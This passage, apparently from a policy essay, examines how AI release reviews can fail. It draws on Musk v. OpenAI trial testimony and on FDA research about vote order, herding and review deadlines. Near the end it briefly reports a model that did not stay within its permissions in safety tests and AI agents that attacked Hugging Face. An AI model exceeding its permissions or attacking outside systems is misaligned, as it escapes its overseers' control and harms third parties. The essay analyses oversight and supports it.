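The witnesses had reasons to see these events as they did. McCauley and Helen Toner, another former director who testified that she had not trusted Altman, had both voted to dismiss him, so they were in effect defending that decision. Murati now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab, and Zilis has close personal ties to Musk. But all of them testified under oath, and some of their testimony was inconvenient for Musk's side. Khaleej Times reports that Murati had still wanted Altman to stay as chief executive. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's own AI company, xAI.

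Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers put the former colleagues' testimony to Altman to attack his credibility. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* quotes one of his replies under questioning as "I have heard people say that", which neither admits nor denies the substance. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, and the company argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor. These claims give a reason to distrust Musk's motives, but they do not address whether the safety board reviewed a particular model.

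Press accounts of the testimony are not always reliable on details. Khaleej Times, which carried a Reuters report, reported that Murati said Altman was "creating chaos" among executives, while Bloomberg Government attributes the chaos to Musk. The Reuters version fits the rest of her testimony better.

The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case depended on OpenAI's charitable mission and the terms of Musk's donations. OpenAI's lawyer said in her closing argument that no evidence showed he had placed any restrictions on the donations (Bloomberg Government, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers early on that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (AP, 2026, *Worries about AI’s risks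 to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk*). A juror could therefore have believed everything Murati and McCauley said about the Deployment Safety Board and still found against Musk.

The verdict therefore neither confirmed nor refuted the testimony about events at the two boards. That testimony seems to us strong evidence that several senior people did not trust what Altman told them about safety reviews. It is weaker evidence about any single incident, since an executive might have misunderstood a lawyer, and Microsoft might have gone ahead in India without anyone at OpenAI intending to avoid a review. Murati went further than the others because she was asked directly about Altman's honesty, but her answer is evidence of what she believed about his statement rather than of what the lawyers had told him.

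### Definitions that trigger review

If OpenAI's lawyers really had decided that a model did not need review by the Deployment Safety Board, they would have kept it from the board without disagreeing about its safety. Most review procedures require a similar decision. The rules may require review of every "new", "major" or "frontier" model (one of the most capable models of its time), and someone has to decide whether the next release qualifies.

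Suppose the rules require every new model to go to the release committee, whose members can amend proposals, but require no outside testing for a variant of an existing model. The chair wants to release a model that the company has adapted for business customers. The committee will require 8 weeks of testing if she classifies it as new, but it gets none if she classifies it as a variant. The engineer and the outsider might both consider the model new, but nobody asks them. The chair would have preferred 2 weeks of testing to none, so she may regret that the rules give her no way to get 2.

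The choice of who applies the definition can therefore matter as much as its wording. Under OpenAI's present rule, the Safety Advisory Group, which conducts the reviews, also settles unclear cases, but only after someone notices that a case is unclear and tells the group. A manager who sincerely believes that a model is just a variant might never raise the question.

A numerical definition leaves less room for judgement. In Oregon, for example, the statutory amount determined which school budgets needed a vote, so a district could not avoid one by calling its budget minor. But the amount rose by 6 per cent a year regardless of what it cost to run a school, and by 1971 it was about 25 times the original figure. Districts that started with a high figure could spend a good deal without a vote, while those that started at zero needed a vote for everything. A rule that covered only models trained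 with more than a fixed amount of computing power could also become outdated as developers learned to build equally capable models with less.

Widening the definition until it covers everything can overload the reviewers. Romer and Rosenthal criticised the plan to review every federal programme at regular intervals, and they expected agencies to benefit particularly if the committees were swamped and became lax. A safety board that had to examine every small change to every model could end up approving most of them unread. Whoever chose which changes the board read carefully would have the same power as a gatekeeper.

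Romer and Rosenthal's results suggest that it matters what happens to cases outside the definition. They found that voters can be better off when officials may raise some taxes without a vote, because the schools then have money even if voters reject a proposal, which leaves officials with less to threaten them with. The equivalent for the release committee would be a rule that gives every variant a few weeks of outside testing without a vote. The chair could then reduce a model's testing by calling it a variant, but could not eliminate it. A later section covers the related problem of successive small upgrades, each too minor to need a review.

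Campbell's testimony about India concerns models that look harmless, which are the hardest to classify. If low-risk models are exempt from review, someone has to estimate a model's risk before the reviewers have seen it, and estimating risk is the reviewers' job. A developer can fairly reply that a brief check is enough when a model barely differs from one that has already passed. That argument might have justified releasing the other two variants of ChatGPT after the safety board had reviewed only one. But the directors could judge this only if they knew that two of the three had not been reviewed, and according to McCauley, Altman had told them otherwise.

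## The order in which members speak and vote

When committee members vote in turn, later voters see how their colleagues voted and may vote with them against their own assessment. Economists call this herding. Similarly, OpenAI's directors had little reason to ask about models that they believed the safety board had already approved.

### How a doubt disappears

Suppose the release committee has five voting members: the chair, the engineer, the outsider, the lawyer and the sales director. This time they all want to release the model if it is safe and hold it back if it is not. At the start they think it is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each then studies the evidence alone and forms an assessment that is right 70 per cent of the time. They vote in turn without discussion, and a member who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own assessment.

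The chair votes first and votes for release, so her assessment must be favourable. The engineer also votes for release. If the engineer's own assessment had been unfavourable, it would have cancelled out the chair's, and the engineer would have voted no. The outsider can therefore infer that both colleagues' assessments were favourable.

The outsider's own assessment is unfavourable. This combination of assessments would occur for 1,000 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 147 of 1,000 safe models and 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 63 of 1,000 unsafe ones. The probability that the model is safe is therefore 147/210, or 70 per cent, so an outsider who wants the right decision votes for release.

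The lawyer knows that the outsider would have voted for release either way, so the lawyer learns nothing from that vote. The lawyer is therefore in the same position as the outsider was and votes for release regardless of their own assessment, as does the sales director. The vote is five to none but reflects only two assessments. If the last three members all had doubts, a simultaneous vote would have gone three to two against release, and someone who knew all five assessments would give the model only a 30 per cent chance of being safe.

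Whoever sets the voting order can change the result. If the outsider and the lawyer had voted first, the same five assessments would have produced a unanimous vote against release. To do this deliberately, the person setting the order would have to know roughly what the members thought, and the members would have to be unaware of the plan.

Across all the possible assessments, the two methods compare as follows:

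| | Voting in turn | Voting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the majority is right | 82% | 84% |
| Chance of a unanimous vote | 58% | 17% |
| Chance that a unanimous vote is right | 84% | 99% |

Herding only slightly worsens the committee's decisions, but it makes a unanimous vote much weaker evidence. This matters most for advisory bodies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follows 97.4 per cent of its advisory committees' unanimous recommendations and 81.8 per cent of their majority recommendations, according to Chan and Markou in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*.

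### The FDA's committees before 2007

The FDA's advisory committees consist of outside experts who usually meet in public for a day. They discuss a new drug or medical device and vote on the agency's questions, but the FDA makes the final decision. Before 2007, members usually voted aloud, one after another. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) reports that the order followed the seating plan, which the chair and the committee's executive secretary decided together. When a committee voted on the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, the member the chair called on first replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

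Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs' Advisory Committees*, found other such remarks in the transcripts. At a 2003 meeting about Ariflo, a lung drug, one member asked to pass and hear the others before deciding. On a later question, another member thought everyone should answer no, with caveats, but voted yes "to go along with what I have heard here so far". That is about as clear an admission of herding as a transcript is likely to contain, although the member may have accepted the others' reading of an ambiguous question.

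From August 2007, members voted at the same time, then announced and explained their votes. The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) raises the concern that earlier votes might influence later ones, "perhaps even subconsciously". It cites the economist Abhijit Banerjee, whose 1992 model of herding is much like the example above.

### Two explanations for fewer unanimous votes

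Chan and Markou compared 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016, which included 1,091 votes. Nearly 45 per cent of the votes were unanimous before the change and about 26 per cent afterwards. The estimated drop is smaller, from 44.5 to 32.1 per cent, after adjusting for differences in the products, questions and members.

Urfalino and Costa's smaller sample suggests that the committees did not become much more divided. The share of unanimous votes fell from 45 per cent (17 of 38) to 36 per cent (30 of 83), but the share with at least three-quarters of members on one side hardly changed (69 per cent before, 71 per cent after). Most of the fall in unanimity may have come from a few members who would once have voted with everyone else.

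Chan and Markou attribute much of the drop to the discussion before the vote. A member who expects to hear colleagues' votes and reasons can stay quiet and learn from them later. If everyone votes at once, she has to find out beforehand what the others know.

To measure how widely a discussion ranged, the researchers used software that represents words as points in a 100-dimensional space, with words of similar meaning close together, and calculated how far the words in each meeting spread out. After the change, the variance in each dimension was about 3.3 per cent higher on average. Members also spoke for more equal amounts of time, and the share of questions that named a committee member rose from 8.0 to 9.9 per cent.

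In their analysis, wider discussion accounts for about half of the fall in unanimity. The estimate of the remaining effect is too imprecise to rule out either zero or an effect as large as the original. The link between discussion and disagreement may also have another cause, since a drug with mixed trial results gives members more to talk about and more to disagree about.

Newham and Midjord attribute the drop to the end of herding. They studied 10,466 yes-or-no votes on drugs between 1996 and 2014, in which unanimity fell from 48 to 29 per cent. Their model assumes that some members rely only on their own assessment while others also consider earlier votes. Votes under the new rule, when nobody could herd, show how often members agree anyway. The order of votes under the old rule then helps to show how many members followed their colleagues.

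They estimate that about half the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, but that members herded in this way in only about 9 per cent of the votes cast in turn. Actual herding was much rarer than willingness to herd because earlier voters often agreed with the member, or the member's own evidence outweighed theirs. Temporary members were more willing to herd than regular ones (55 per cent compared with 38 per cent).

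Even a little herding can make unanimous results much more common, because a single dissenter prevents unanimity. In one of Newham and Midjord's simulations, 8.4 per cent of votes were herd votes, and this raised the share of unanimous results from 28.5 to 42.6 per cent. But their model leaves out discussion. If the old rule led to narrower discussions, members may have reached more similar opinions before anyone voted, and the model's estimate of herding could include some of that similarity.

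An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling committees that they will vote in turn, then having some of them vote simultaneously after the discussion. Those committees would have had the narrower discussion but no chance to herd. If they were as unanimous as committees that did vote in turn, the discussion would explain the drop. If they were as divided as committees that had expected a simultaneous vote all along, herding would explain it. A simpler test would be to have members write down their votes just before voting aloud in turn, and see whether late voters changed theirs.

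The existing data offer only a weak test. Newham and Midjord found that members voting in turn were about 6 percentage points more likely to vote the same way as the person before them. They consider this consistent with herding but not conclusive. Narrower discussion could produce the same pattern, although it would not obviously affect late voters more than early ones. We think both explanations are probably partly right.

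### Whether the advice improved

An article from Goizueta Business School, at Chan's university, makes a stronger claim about the quality of decisions. *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions* reports that 3.4 per cent of drugs and products approved after simultaneous voting were later discontinued or recalled, compared with 8.6 per cent before the practice was adopted. It quotes Chan as saying that decisions made this way are "more than twice as effective".

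The study supports a narrower claim because its percentages leave out devices and cover only new drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA then approved. Chan and Markou counted how many of these drugs left the market because of safety or efficacy problems. They also counted later boxed warnings, the FDA's most serious safety warnings on drug labels.

| What happened after approval | Before the voting change | After it |
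|---|---|---|
| The drug left the market | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| A drug without a boxed warning received one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| A drug with a boxed warning received a stronger one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

The headline comparison therefore depends on 11 drugs. The older drugs had also been on sale longer, which gave problems more time to appear. When Chan and Markou adjusted for this, only the fall in new boxed warnings was statistically significant.

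That fall is better evidence, but it has another possible explanation. The FDA put a boxed warning on 39 per cent of the earlier drugs at approval and 53 per cent of the later ones, which left fewer warnings to add afterwards. Committees may have become better at spotting risks, as Chan and Markou believe. The FDA may also have become more cautious after Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 and critics blamed the agency for not acting sooner.

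The committees recommended 67 per cent of the drugs they considered before the change and 72 per cent after it, so rejecting more drugs does not seem to explain why they made fewer mistakes. Nobody can tell from these data whether they rejected fewer good drugs, because rejected drugs rarely reach the market.

### Who speaks first

When members vote simultaneously, they can't follow earlier votes, but they can still follow earlier speakers. In *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, Broniatowski and Magee studied non-unanimous votes on device approval by the FDA's panel on heart and circulatory devices from 1997 to 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to be in the minority. This was true even when the panel voted simultaneously, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.045, compared with 0.0058 when members voted in turn).

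This does not rule out herding, though it looks like the opposite, since herding should draw late voters into the majority. The study left out unanimous votes, so it would have missed any vote in which every doubter went along. The majority may also have formed around the views that members heard first. Broniatowski told MIT News, in *New paper examines how seating of FDA advisory committee members might impact*, that someone has to speak first and will probably have some influence. He thought it better to learn how to use such influences than to try to eliminate them.

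*A Method for Analysis of Expert Committee Decision-Making*, which covers 37 meetings of the same panel, found that members from similar medical specialties tended to vote alike. If they also sat together, some of the apparent effect of speaking order might be due to specialty. On the drug committees, Newham and Midjord found no link between voting order and characteristics such as members' education, but they did not study this panel.

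How much each member says may matter too. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues, 2022) examined 49 meetings from 2011 to 2016. For every extra 100 words a member spoke, their odds of not voting with the majority were about 4 per cent higher. Speaking may help members keep their own opinions, but members who disagree may also have more to say.

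### What else changed around 2007

The new rule applied to all the committees, so Chan and Markou had no comparison group that kept voting in turn. They could only compare the periods before and after the change, and anything else that changed at about the same time could account for part of the difference.

One such change was in membership. In March 2007 the FDA issued draft rules on members' conflicts of interest, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Takes Several Steps to Strengthen the Advisory Committee Process*. *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees* found that an Act of Congress that in effect excluded members with financial conflicts sharply reduced the committees' average expertise. Less expert members might agree less often whatever the voting procedure. Chan and Markou therefore adjusted for conflicts of interest and compared committees with largely the same members before and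 after the change in voting procedure. They also repeated the analysis using only the three years on either side of that change. Their results held up, so a change in membership is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Those checks cannot rule out other changes that affected the same people at the same time. The FDA also told chairs to encourage a "robust discussion" and ask for every member's views before the vote, so this instruction might have widened the discussion, rather than members' reaction to the voting method.

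The end of voting aloud was another such change. When members voted aloud, they could say "yes, but only for children", and the chair would usually count it as a yes. In 2005 a committee voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx should return to the market. Urfalino and Costa judged that four of the yes votes came with conditions that changed the question, which left 13 clear votes in favour and 15 against. After the reform, members with conditions had to choose yes, no or abstain, and abstentions rose from 0.5 to 4.1 per cent of votes. Some of the new disagreement may therefore have existed before the reform but gone uncounted. Abstentions alone probably explain little of the new disagreement, since Newham and Midjord found a similar fall in unanimity using only yes and no votes.

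The date of the switch to simultaneous voting is also less clear for devices than for drugs. Gibbs and Gibbs (2019) report in *PMA Advisory Panels* that device panels switched in 2010, whereas Chan and Markou use August 2007 for both drugs and devices. Some panels had voted simultaneously even earlier. Classifying meetings under the wrong voting procedure would usually make a real effect look smaller.

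Gibbs and Gibbs found more agreement on device panels after the switch, which is harder to reconcile with either explanation. But the FDA also replaced the panels' single question about approval with three, on safety, effectiveness and the balance of benefits and risks. It also seems to have sent the panels stronger applications, since it approved 26 of the 37 devices that went to panels under the old system and 48 of 52 under the new one. The device results therefore do not show that simultaneous voting increases agreement, but they are a reason not to assume that it always reduces it.

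### Voting at once as a safeguard

A committee that already meets and votes can adopt simultaneous voting with almost no extra effort or expense. Under the FDA's guidance, the chair should settle the wording of the question and the voting method beforehand. Members then vote at the same time, someone reads each name and vote into the record, and members may explain their votes. Electronic buttons work better than raised hands because a hesitant member can see how others are voting before raising a hand. The FDA decided against secret ballots because it wants to know which expert holds which opinion.

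Simultaneous voting addresses both herding and narrow discussion, so the case for it does not depend on which caused the old unanimity. Cutting discussion short to protect members' independence would be a mistake. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (2024) estimates that deliberation makes the FDA committees' decisions significantly more accurate, though it also finds that changing the rules of deliberation does not always help. To limit the first speaker's influence, a chair could speak last, vary who begins, or have members write down an initial view before the discussion, but the FDA studies do not test these measures.

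The voting method may matter less in AI companies, where one person often makes the final decision. But the order in which members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group speak could still influence that decision, especially if the chair or a senior manager speaks first.

Herding could also happen between bodies that act one after another. By the time the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board considers a model, its members may know that the Safety Advisory Group and management have both supported release. A director who has doubts is then in much the same position as the outsider, and might reasonably defer. The committee cannot easily vote at the same time as management, but its members could record their own views of the test results before they hear management's decision.

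## Deadlines and the time allowed for review

Even if the directors on OpenAI's safety committee recorded their own views before hearing management's decision, those views would depend on how much time the testers had. In voting theory, a deadline matters mainly because it creates a fixed last round, which can help a chair get the outcome she wants. In a review, a deadline also limits the evidence members have when they vote, and it may lead them to accept less evidence than they otherwise would.

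### How a penalty for lateness changes a decision

Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw, and each week of testing has a 20 per cent chance of finding the flaw if there is one. Out of 1,000 such models, about 100 are flawed. Two weeks of testing catch 36 of these, which leaves 64 flawed models among the 964 that have passed. A model with two clean weeks therefore still has a 6.6 per cent chance of being flawed. After *n* clean weeks, the remaining risk is

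0.1 × 0.8ⁿ ÷ (0.1 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.9).

| Clean weeks | Flawed models still undetected, per 1,000 | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% |
| 2 | 64 | 6.6% |
| 4 | 41 | 4.4% |
| 6 | 26 | 2.8% |
| 8 | 17 | 1.8% |

A reviewer who accepts a risk of at most 2 per cent needs eight weeks, because the risk after seven weeks is still 2.3 per cent.

Suppose her limit is 2 per cent because she counts a release as a gain of 1 and a flaw in the released model as a loss of 50. She approves when 50 times the risk is no more than 1. Her employer now gives her four weeks, with a penalty for lateness that she counts as a loss of 1.5. Approving on time is now worth 2.5 to her, so her limit rises to 5 per cent. After four clean weeks the risk is 4.4 per cent, and she approves, although the deadline hasn't changed her opinion of the model or of the harm a flaw would do.

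The employer could easily misjudge how large the penalty needs to be. A penalty of 1 would raise her limit only to 4 per cent, so she would miss the deadline. She could then no longer avoid the penalty, so her limit would return to 2 per cent and the review would take eight weeks. A two-week deadline with the original penalty of 1.5 would also fail, because the risk after two weeks is above 5 per cent. Moving that deadline to four weeks would therefore shorten the review from eight weeks to four.

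Carpenter and Grimmer (2009), in *The Downside of Deadlines*, analyse a more realistic version, in which a regulator receives a steady flow of evidence about a product's quality and occasional news of serious harm. The regulator approves the product once the evidence passes a bar. A bonus for approving before the deadline lowers the bar, which jumps back up when the deadline passes. They prove that a larger bonus never slows an approval or reduces the chance of approving a bad product. They also prove that the regulator approves nothing for a while just after the deadline, like the reviewer above in weeks five to seven. In their simulations, wrongful approvals hardly increased as the bonus grew from a low level, then rose steeply over a narrow range. A legislature that tried a mild penalty and saw no harm could therefore badly underestimate the harm from a slightly larger one.

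The four-week deadline lets through 24 more flawed models per 1,000 than an eight-week review. It also makes 900 sound models available four weeks earlier, which comes to about 150 weeks of earlier access for each additional flawed release. That might be a good exchange for a writing assistant, but probably not for a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

Extra staff can make up for lost time. If two teams test independently and each has a 20 per cent chance of finding a flaw in a given week, they are as likely to miss it after four weeks as one team would be after eight. This works only if the tests can run side by side and the teams do not overlook the same things.

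### Drug approvals just before the deadline

Drug regulation is the best place to see what happens to products that reviewers approved under time pressure. Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and the agency has worked to target times. It aims to decide on 90 per cent of applications for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, within six months. For other drugs the target was 12 months at first and 10 months from 1997. No law forces the FDA to meet a particular deadline, but Congress considers its record of meeting the targets when deciding whether to renew its authority to collect the fees.

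In March 2008, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, by Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn. They compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before the review deadline with drugs it approved at any other time. They counted a later withdrawal for safety reasons or a new boxed warning as a severe safety problem.

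*Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, from KFF Health News, describes a study of 313 drugs approved between 1993 and 2004. Severe problems later emerged with 14 of the 97 drugs approved just before the deadline (14 per cent) and 7 of the other 216 (3 per cent). The difference is large, but it depends on only 21 drugs. From those counts, the odds of a severe problem were about five times as high for drugs approved just before the deadline, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 13.

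The FDA disputed both the data and the interpretation. Its officials could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, and one of them, Douglas Throckmorton, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. In the study, fewer than a third fell into that group. The two sides may have measured from different dates, because a company can resubmit an application after a refusal and start a new review period. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug evaluation, called the deadlines "guidelines" and said the agency would not approve a drug if it was not ready.

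Carpenter published corrected figures in the journal that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the corrected figures, 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near the deadline had severe problems, compared with 5 per cent of 226 others. Carpenter admitted to missing four or five boxed warnings but said that the FDA's own records were missing "a whole bunch". The new percentages imply an odds ratio of a little over 3, with an interval from about 1.4 to 8. The association remained after the correction but was weaker than the original headline suggested.

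### The 2012 follow-up and its critics

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, first examined whether deadlines had changed when the FDA approved drugs. Using data on 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still under review in each month. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, that chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and it fell steeply by the eighth. Before the deadlines existed, approval had been unusually unlikely in the sixth month.

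Approvals of standard drugs bunched in the twelfth month when the deadline was 12 months, and in the tenth month after Congress shortened it to 10. The shorter deadline seems to be the only plausible cause of the two-month shift, and Throckmorton's remark about approvals at the deadline supports this explanation.

It is harder to tell whether the bunching made the drugs less safe. The researchers followed 337 drugs approved after 1992 and adjusted for the disease, the year, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience. The intervals below are calculated from the published coefficients and standard errors.

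| What happened after approval | Odds ratio for approval near the deadline | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New boxed warning | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
| A dosage form left the market | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

Drugs approved near the deadline also had more safety alerts. Few drugs were withdrawn, so the interval for withdrawals is very wide and the figure of 6.9 is an imprecise estimate of the size of any effect.

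Two comparisons suggest that the pattern does not arise just because easy drugs get through early and difficult ones are still waiting near the deadline. The original comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which should be more difficult still. The researchers also compared drugs approved near the deadline with drugs approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed, and reached similar results.

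They suspect that the damage happens at the end of the review, when the FDA settles the wording of the label and consults outside experts. In a 2003 survey by the Inspector General of the health department, FDA staff complained of a rush to finalise labels. The agency was also less likely to consult an advisory committee about a drug after it began working to deadlines. It may have been least likely to do so for drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline, but that result was statistically significant in only one of two models.

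Critics with ties to the FDA answered this study as well. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the study contained clear data errors and left out obvious differences between the drugs. With their own data and adjustments, they found the link between time pressure and later safety problems "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an obvious interest in the answer, but Carpenter also had an interest in defending his published finding.

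Some of the disagreement may be about which adjustments are fair. Reviewers accept more risk in a priority drug because it treats a more serious condition, and the 2012 study adjusted for that. According to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, FDA officials also found that drugs with a boxed warning at approval were nearly four times as likely to receive another later. Adjusting for the first warning seems sensible if it identifies drugs that were dangerous to begin with. But the FDA decides on that warning during the same final weeks of review, so if a deadline leads to a poor label, the adjustment could hide part of the harm.

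We think there is strong evidence that deadlines changed when drugs were approved, and suggestive but unsettled evidence that they made drugs less safe. The estimates depend on a few dozen drugs at most, and a handful of corrections to the records can change them substantially. Carpenter himself said in 2008 that nobody could point to a single drug and show that two more months of review would have made the difference.

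The theory also differs from the FDA's practice, because Carpenter and Grimmer's regulator earns the bonus only by approving, whereas the FDA meets its target with any decision, including a refusal. An official with doubts could therefore meet the target by refusing approval. The 2012 study left out rejected drugs, partly because the data were incomplete, so it cannot show how often officials did this.

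### Rushes without a formal deadline

People may hurry even when nobody has set them a deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examined drug approvals since 1980 in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15 per cent of approvals in the United States and 21 per cent elsewhere, compared with about 8 per cent if approvals were spread evenly over the year.

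Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month and before holidays. They increased in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States but not in other countries. They surged in the week before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea, but not in the United States or Europe. A worldwide trend in drug development would not follow each country's holidays.

The official targets do not explain the pattern either. They run from the date of each application, and they differ between countries, from 210 days for an ordinary review in the European Union to 360 in Japan. A US budget deadline would not explain it, because that would produce a rush in September, when the fiscal year ends. Cohen and colleagues think officials like to finish pending work before a break or a new year.

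In the United States, drugs approved in December had about 20 per cent more reports of adverse effects than other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year. The estimate is consistent with anything from no difference to about 50 per cent more. The European estimate is similar in size and more precise. Drugs approved in December had even more reports when that month had an unusually large share of the year's approvals, as one would expect if officials had less time to review each one.

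The American result held after adjustments for how widely people used each drug, so a larger number of patients does not seem to explain the additional reports. The December drugs were also no more novel than others, which is some evidence that officials did not leave the hardest cases until last.

The problem seems to lie in when officials approved a drug rather than in when the company applied. Companies might have timed their applications so that reviews would end in December, when officials were busy and careless. To test this, Cohen and colleagues used application dates to work out which American drugs would have been due in December if every review had run to schedule. Those drugs had no more adverse effects than others.

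Cohen and colleagues suggest that hurried officials lean towards approving drugs, even though they could reject them just as quickly. The researchers' proposed reasons are that the public can count approvals at once, a rejection brings immediate complaints, and harm from an approved drug may take years to appear. They could not test this fully because they had no dates for rejections.

Cohen and colleagues estimate that the December pattern leads to between 1,400 and 9,000 additional deaths a year, but this estimate is much less secure than the pattern itself. The lower figure assumes 77 December approvals a year in the United States and the European Union, with about 1,200 adverse reports per drug. A fifth more reports would mean about 18,500 extra, of which 7.6 per cent involve a death. But a report records only a suspicion that a drug caused harm, so the calculation could overstate or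 understate the number of deaths. It also leaves out patients who benefited from receiving a good drug sooner. Cohen and colleagues say that the net effect on welfare is unclear, although even a regulator that was too cautious in general would have no reason to relax only in December.

The finding gives a release committee a reason to check the calendar as well as the formal timetable. A vote scheduled for the last working day before a holiday may get a hurried review, even if no rule requires a decision by then and nobody chose the date to rush the review.

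### Shorter testing at OpenAI

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for testing the safety of its models. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had just days for evaluations, and that the testing had become less thorough. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 underwent six months of testing before its release in 2023, whereas testers had only days with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. Sources attributed the hurry to competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

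OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This is reasonable in principle, because in the example above one week of automated testing could replace all eight weeks if it had an 83 per cent chance of finding the flaw. But supporting the claim would take evidence of how many flaws the faster tests find. Comparing the lengths of the testing periods doesn't provide that evidence for either side, since the six months with GPT-4 may have included a good deal of waiting.

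Automation is a weaker answer to the newspaper's other allegation. OpenAI had committed to testing adapted versions of its models to see how far someone could push them towards uses such as developing biological weapons. These tests require custom data, further training and outside experts. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. If so, OpenAI had omitted this kind of test for its newer models, and running the other tests faster would not replace it. OpenAI said that no standard required such additional training and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

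Outside evaluators may have even less time. The same calculation works for the figures on SecureBio's biology tests of Astra and for the voluntary standard for independent evaluations, if five business days count as a week.

| Business days of testing | Source of the figure | Risk left in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | What SecureBio received | 8.5% |
| 5 | What SecureBio and OpenAI had agreed | 8.2% |
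| 20 | What independent evaluations often need, at minimum, under the voluntary standard | 4.4% |
| 40 | What the reviewer with a 2 per cent limit needs | 1.8% |

On these assumptions, losing the fifth day mattered much less than agreeing to five days in the first place. The percentages are invented and don't measure Astra's actual risk. OpenAI also ran its own tests, so SecureBio's days were only part of the total. But evaluators may spend their first days learning how to use a new model, in which case a very short test would find even less than the table suggests.

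### The release that OpenAI called off

Companies sometimes hold back a model despite competition and a planned launch. OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its permissions, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters covered in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The decision must have put OpenAI at a disadvantage against its rivals, and it is good evidence that the company will act on a bad result even when a launch date is close.

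A cancelled release is weaker evidence that OpenAI allows enough time for testing. The reviewer in the example also refuses any model in which she finds a flaw, whatever her deadline. The deadline does harm when she approves a model with flaws she has not found, and we cannot tell from a cancelled release how many such flaws are in the models that were released.

The circumstances may have mattered too. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another incident soon after the launch would have been especially damaging. In terms of the example, OpenAI may have begun to put the loss from a flawed release at much more than 50, which would lower the risk it was willing to accept. That change might fade as people forget the attack.

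Researchers who commented at the time mostly welcomed the decision but wanted someone other than the company to have a say in such cases. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight and warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed would not necessarily remove the cause of the failures. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted that the public information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. OpenAI may therefore have been too cautious, although neither researcher suggested that.

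### The case for deadlines

A reviewer without a deadline can be too careful. People are likely to blame her if she approves a flawed product, but few will notice the benefits they missed while she kept testing. If that led her to insist on a risk below 0.1 per cent, the model in the example would need 22 clean weeks. Compared with an eight-week review, the additional testing would catch about 16 more flawed models per 1,000 and delay 900 sound ones by 14 weeks. That is nearly 800 weeks of delay to sound models for each additional flawed one caught, more than five times as much as in the second month of testing.

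The FDA's history shows how reviews can lengthen. In the 1950s it approved most new drugs within a few months, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Deadlines May Compromise Drug Safety by Rushing Approval* (2008). It added steps after disasters such as thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Each step may have been justified, but sick people had to wait longer for useful drugs. The average review took 33 months by 1991 and 19 months ten years later, under the deadlines.

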